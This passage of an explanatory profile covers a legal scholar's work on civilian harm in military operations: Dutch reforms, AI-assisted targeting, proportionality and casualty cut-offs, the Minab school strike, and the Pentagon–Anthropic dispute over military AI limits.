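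- publish statistics on its use of weapons at least monthly;
- create a team to track and investigate possible harm during a mission;
- give civilians a usable way to report harm, tell them the outcome, and set up a fund for voluntary payments;
- agree minimum standards with coalition partners before joining them;
- warn Parliament of the risks to civilians even when Dutch forces only train or supply intelligence to someone else.

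Several of these resemble what Dorsey had asked of the EU, especially the published figures, the compensation and the attention to countries that only assist. The Dutch ministry went further than the Council did. It had to respond to a scandal and did not need every other EU government to agree.

By May 2024 the ministry had set up a team on the protection of civilians, begun a study of its own practices and promised a reporting mechanism. New rules required the team to analyse the risks to civilians in deployments under Article 100 of the constitution, which obliges the government to inform Parliament when it sends troops abroad. The ministry had also released a database of about 2,200 weapons that Dutch F-16s used over Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018.

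In their two-part post *Policy Recommendations to Meaningfully Mitigate Civilian Harm in Military Operations*, Karlshøj-Pedersen and Dorsey (2024) praised the release but listed its faults. The database did not give the type of munition or the effect on civilians, described locations inconsistently and was only in English. As a result, many Iraqis could not have used it to find the strike that hit their street. Nobody had said whether more data would follow.

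Compensation was the largest gap. The ministry had no general policy on voluntary payments and decided case by case, which left victims to sue. In 2022 a Dutch court found that the families of civilians killed by air strikes at Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007 had a right to reparation. Karlshøj-Pedersen and Dorsey favoured an official fund, which would spare families such a wait and give soldiers more certainty.

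None of the 16 recommendations mentions AI, but in the first part of their post, Karlshøj-Pedersen and Dorsey argued that minimum standards for coalitions matter more as armed forces use AI to speed up targeting. Faster decisions leave less time for precautions, and a Dutch crew might one day bomb a target that an ally's software had suggested. The Netherlands would need to decide in advance what information it must see before such a strike. According to HCSS's profile of Dorsey, the consortium now advises the ministry on how to protect civilians as the Dutch armed forces adopt AI, but the published recommendations do not show what that advice is.

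### Editor, campaigner and adviser

Dorsey edits a blog that lawyers and officials read, helps govern Airwars, which campaigns on civilian harm, and advises a ministry that Airwars monitors. The combination is useful because the ministry wanted people who knew how to investigate a strike. It also creates interests that readers should know about. For example, the consortium asked the ministry to publish strike data in a form that monitoring organisations such as Airwars could reuse.

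Her bylines do not always disclose these interests. The essay on the boat strikes mentions her seat on the Airwars board. The 2024 post on the Dutch recommendations calls Airwars "a trusted source" for several militaries. It discloses that both authors belong to the consortium and that Karlshøj-Pedersen works for Airwars, but not that Dorsey sits on its board. The introduction that credits Airwars with the coalition's admissions also omits the seat, as do the bylines of her 2026 posts listed on Opinio Juris' *Author* page, one of which concerns an American bombing of a school in Iran. Her profile on the blog lists the seat, so she is hardly hiding the connection, but someone who reads only one of these posts would not know about it.

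## How did she come to lead research on algorithmic warfare, and what has she argued?

When Dorsey published her last paper on European drone policy, in 2021, her university job was mainly teaching. She had lectured at the University of Amsterdam until 2020, then became an assistant professor at Utrecht University. E-International Relations gave her full title as Assistant Professor of Education in International and European Law. She worked in the law school's Legal Skills Academy, which builds practical exercises into bachelor's and master's degrees, and taught students how law can serve a policy goal or a human rights campaign.

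She also used her campaigning contacts. The university's Public International Law and Human Rights Clinic gave an organisation working on civilian casualties advice on IHL that helped with its own reporting. Dorsey also helps teach open-source investigation.

In the same 2021 interview, she asked how states could take people "out of the loop" in the next generation of weapons and "expect things to go well" when they had not agreed on a legal framework for drones, which people still fully controlled. The argument only partly carries over from drones to AI. Governments disagreed about drones largely because they disagreed about where an armed conflict exists and what counts as an imminent attack, and better software would not resolve those disagreements. AI also creates a problem in wars where everyone accepts that IHL applies, because the people who approve a strike may no longer exercise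 the judgement that the law requires of them. Most of her later work is about this problem.

### Realities of Algorithmic Warfare

The research project began on 1 December 2022 and is due to end on 1 January 2027, according to Utrecht University's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare Programme*. Its funders are Institutions for Open Societies and UGlobe, two interdisciplinary programmes at Utrecht, and FWO, the Flemish research foundation.

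Dorsey co-directs the project with Lauren Gould, an associate professor of conflict studies. Utrecht University's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare* lists the two as project leaders and Marijn Hoijtink, who studies military technology, as a member. But Hoijtink's University of Antwerp profile says she co-leads the project with Gould. The different titles may reflect a collaboration between the two universities.

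Researchers from law, conflict studies, international relations and media studies examine why armed forces develop these systems, where they try them out, how autonomous the systems really are, and how they affect civilians and democratic control of the armed forces. They study loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and Habsora, Israeli software that identifies targets, among other systems. The project's emphasis has changed somewhat. In an earlier description, Utrecht University wrote that autonomy in war brought "opportunities as well as serious risks". The current description mentions opportunities only as the view of developers and armed forces, but states the risks directly.

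In February 2023 the Dutch government hosted the first global summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, where Dorsey, Gould and Hoijtink were among the panellists at a session named after the project. Tim Sweijs, research director of HCSS, said there that AI was changing war as it was integrated into existing applications, and not yet through "Battalions of Anthropomorphic Terminators" (HCSS, 2023). Dorsey's research starts from much the same observation.

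At the summit, the Dutch government also launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, with HCSS as its secretariat. Dorsey serves on it as an expert and wrote a policy note for its expert series, which the British foreign ministry funded. The experts chose their own subjects, and their notes do not represent the commission's views.

### *Keeping Our Humanity*

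Dorsey wrote her doctoral thesis under Cedric Ryngaert and Brianne McGonigle Leyh. Its five core chapters draw on research she had published or placed elsewhere, including in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

The thesis extends her 2021 drone paper's framework of legality, transparency and accountability to AI, and puts civilian harm mitigation at its centre. Utrecht University summarises her idea of operational legitimacy as the "worthiness of support" that armed forces earn from policymakers, lawyers, civil society and the public. Dorsey treats IHL as a minimum, so legality alone cannot establish this legitimacy. Mitigation also makes the other parts of the framework workable, because a force that has never tracked the harm it causes cannot publish accurate information about it or properly answer for it.

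Defining legitimacy as worthiness helps with a problem the 2021 paper left open, that governments can avoid controversy by hiding what they do. A secret, unlawful strike may not reduce public support for a government, but it still does not deserve any support. However, Dorsey also calls mitigation a strategic imperative, vital to operational success and public support, and that claim depends on the support people actually give. The United States is a difficult case here. Its armed forces had written mitigation into their doctrine, yet Amnesty International USA says that the Trump administration slashed the Pentagon's programmes for it, which suggests that the strategic argument did not persuade the people in charge.

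### Why a number cannot settle proportionality

In an article on proportionality published online in January 2026, Dorsey follows a strike through the joint targeting cycle, the procedure that the United States and NATO use. Staff set objectives, find and verify targets, compare weapons, assign forces, carry out the attack and assess the result. Armed forces reportedly use AI decision-support systems mainly to develop targets, compare weapons and carry out attacks. By the time a commander has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, software may have shaped much of what they know.

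The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm. In its commentary on the rule, the International Committee of the Red Cross allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and asks for common sense and good faith. The limit is what a reasonable commander with the same information would have concluded. Dorsey adds that, besides deaths, the harm to be weighed includes mental injury, displacement and the loss of homes, livelihoods and infrastructure.

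Armed forces have nevertheless long sought numbers, a habit Dorsey calls "quantification logics". In Vietnam, the US military scored villages on enemy presence and government control through its Hamlet Evaluation System, but the inputs were subjective and people manipulated the data. Ignoring what cannot be measured became known as the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary of the time. Later, computer models, including one nicknamed "Bugsplat", estimated how many civilians a bomb would kill. Dorsey points out that such models often omit secondary explosions, like those that devastated Hawija.

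Dorsey gives most attention to the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the highest number of expected civilian deaths a commander may accept without asking a superior. She says the United States introduced it in 2011, though she also mentions a reported threshold of 30 in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003. The Pentagon had dropped the value from its doctrine by 2018, but she believes it still influences allies' practice.

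A casualty cut-off determines who may approve a strike, but the same legal rules apply above and below it. In an invented example, software estimates that a strike on a house will kill 8 civilians, and the cut-off is 10. The commander on duty may therefore decide without consulting a superior. Nobody has yet compared the 8 deaths with the military advantage. They may not be excessive if the man in the house is about to launch rockets at a town, but they almost certainly are if he is a driver whom his group will replace by the morning. Nobody has checked, either, whether waiting until most of the 8 leave for work would reduce the deaths, or whether fuel stored next door could increase them. If the estimate were 12, the decision would go to a superior, who might lawfully approve the strike.

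Geoffrey Corn, an American expert on the law of war whom Dorsey cites, makes the same point in defence of cut-offs, arguing that their designers meant them to send difficult cases up the chain of command, not to define what is lawful. Dorsey accepts that this was the intention but objects that people tend to judge later information by the first figure they hear, an effect known as anchoring. An officer who knows that 10 deaths are routine may see 8 as a good result and stop looking for a way to reach zero.

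She expects AI to make this worse by producing more targets and estimates in less time. Officers under pressure may trust the output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and may gradually lose the skill to check it. The software may also present a few ranked options without showing how many others it discarded, which Dorsey compares to "looking at the world through a straw".

The history convincingly shows that armed forces were treating civilian deaths as a matter of thresholds well before they had modern AI. The predicted effects on commanders are less certain, since much of the evidence comes from other fields. For example, she cites a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI support. It is reasonable to worry that targeting staff would lose skills in the same way, but researchers would need to test whether they do.

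Dorsey goes too far when she writes that algorithmic systems "will always lack the flexibility" for the qualitative side of military decisions. She cites studies in which language models missed subtle meanings and got worse when engineers compressed them, but findings about particular models can't show what all future systems will lack. Her legal conclusion doesn't depend on this prediction, because international humanitarian law places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and would still do so if a machine's estimates became better than theirs.

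Dorsey wants armed forces to slow the process in places by adding points where people must stop and make the legal decision. She wants commanders to be trained by comparing past cases rather than by applying thresholds. She also wants armed forces to measure the actual harm after a strike in the same terms as the forecast, to improve later forecasts. She argues that governments should discuss decision-support systems as seriously as autonomous weapons, which have been the focus of UN talks in Geneva since 2013.

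Armed forces buy these systems largely for their speed, and a commander who pauses may lose the target or be hit first. Dorsey proposes adjusting the length of the pause to the risk of the operation. This is sensible for a planned strike on a building but much harder to apply when missiles are already in the air.

### The case that AI can protect civilians

Many civilians die because an attacker misidentifies a target or does not know who is nearby, and software that detects what a tired analyst has missed could save some of them. Larry Lewis, an analyst Dorsey and Amaral relied on in 2021, has co-written a study on using AI to mitigate civilian harm. Dorsey (2025) cites that study in *Proportionality under Pressure*, her note for the Global Commission, and concedes that AI can improve situational awareness and in some cases help prevent violations of IHL. She is more guarded about the benefits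 in her journal article, where she acknowledges that some systems may have them but says she will concentrate on the risks that emerge when the systems are used.

In a simple version of the protective use, software would compare a target list with public sources such as Google Maps, and a person would review anything that looks civilian. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope for such a check.

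Dorsey and Taylor Woodcock, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argue that people and software jointly produce the result, and that asking whether AI is preferable if it makes fewer mistakes than humans overlooks this. That is true, but one can still ask whether officers with the software harm fewer civilians than officers without it. The answer probably depends on what the software is for. A system that generates targets reduces the time available per target, while one that searches for reasons not to strike adds a precaution. Dorsey's recommendations allow for the second kind, because she wants systems that give people space to reflect and object.

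### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead and identified 123 of them as children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same totals. The mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

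The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although AP (2026) reported that the military had evidence of what happened almost immediately. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its investigation or announced a release date. Bloomberg had reported the week before that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

In mid-July, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) wrote in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the public was asking too narrow a question by focusing on whether an AI system had mistaken a school for a military site. They thought the error was older. Analysts had reportedly raised concerns about the site's classification years earlier, and nobody had corrected it. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a documentary that target records went years without review, although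 internal rules required one every three to five years. On Woodcock and Dorsey's account, AI then used the outdated entry in an operation that moved too fast for people to catch the error.

They also cite reports that US forces hit about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of which came from Grok, xAI's language model. The total works out to roughly one target every 70 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so nobody had only 70 seconds per target, but the rate gives some idea of the pressure on anyone who was supposed to verify the targets.

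The evidence for AI's general use in the campaign is stronger than the evidence for its part in the attack on the school. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) notes that senior US officials have said the military used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes, to identify priority targets. The account of Maven's part in the school attack rests on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who were involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff trusted the recommendations too much. They did not say that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment.

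Other sources blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Woodcock and Dorsey also trace the error to human neglect of the records, so the accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. Whether a slower process would have caught the error remains disputed. Bloomberg's report of excessive trust in Maven comes closest to direct evidence for the automation bias that Dorsey had described in January. But Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which it linked to staff cuts, and those cuts could have been fatal with or without AI.

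Woodcock and Dorsey mark much of this as reported, and they qualify the former analyst's testimony with "if accurate" and "if substantiated". They are less careful in stating as fact that AI incorporated the faulty intelligence into the operation. Their legal argument is more secure, because it would hold even if the investigation cleared the software. They argue that, given the duty to verify targets, a commander who knew or should have known that the records were unreliable cannot simply claim an honest mistake.

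The Minab case also supports Dorsey's argument that precautions come before proportionality. If staff believed the building was a military facility, an estimate of civilian deaths could have been near zero and passed any cut-off. Public information and satellite images showed a school there, so the automatic comparison with public maps might well have flagged it. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

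### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two days before the strike, Dorsey, Schwarz and three colleagues had published *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), a post on another dispute over military AI. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to let the US government use it for fully autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government stopped using Claude and blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The five who wrote the post come from law, political theory, international relations, engineering and ethics, and all sit on an advisory board on legal reviews, the checks a state makes on whether a new weapon is lawful.

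Dorsey returned to the dispute in August in *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026), written with Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. A central question in the paper is who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits on AI in war. They discuss it together with model evaluation, which means testing how an AI model behaves.

Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare would not cover decision support, the use of AI that worries Dorsey most. In decision support, a person approves each strike, so a supplier can forbid autonomous weapons and still provide software that influences which targets the person sees. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that the US military had integrated Claude into Maven for the war in Iran. Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets, according to a *New York Times* report carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault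 in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty. A company without that knowledge would struggle to enforce any limit on decision support.

Testing the model by itself would not be enough either. If the reports on Minab are right, the failure came from an outdated record, a fast process and staff who trusted the list. A model could pass every accuracy test and still contribute to such a strike, so a useful evaluation would have to include the database, the officers and the time they have to decide.
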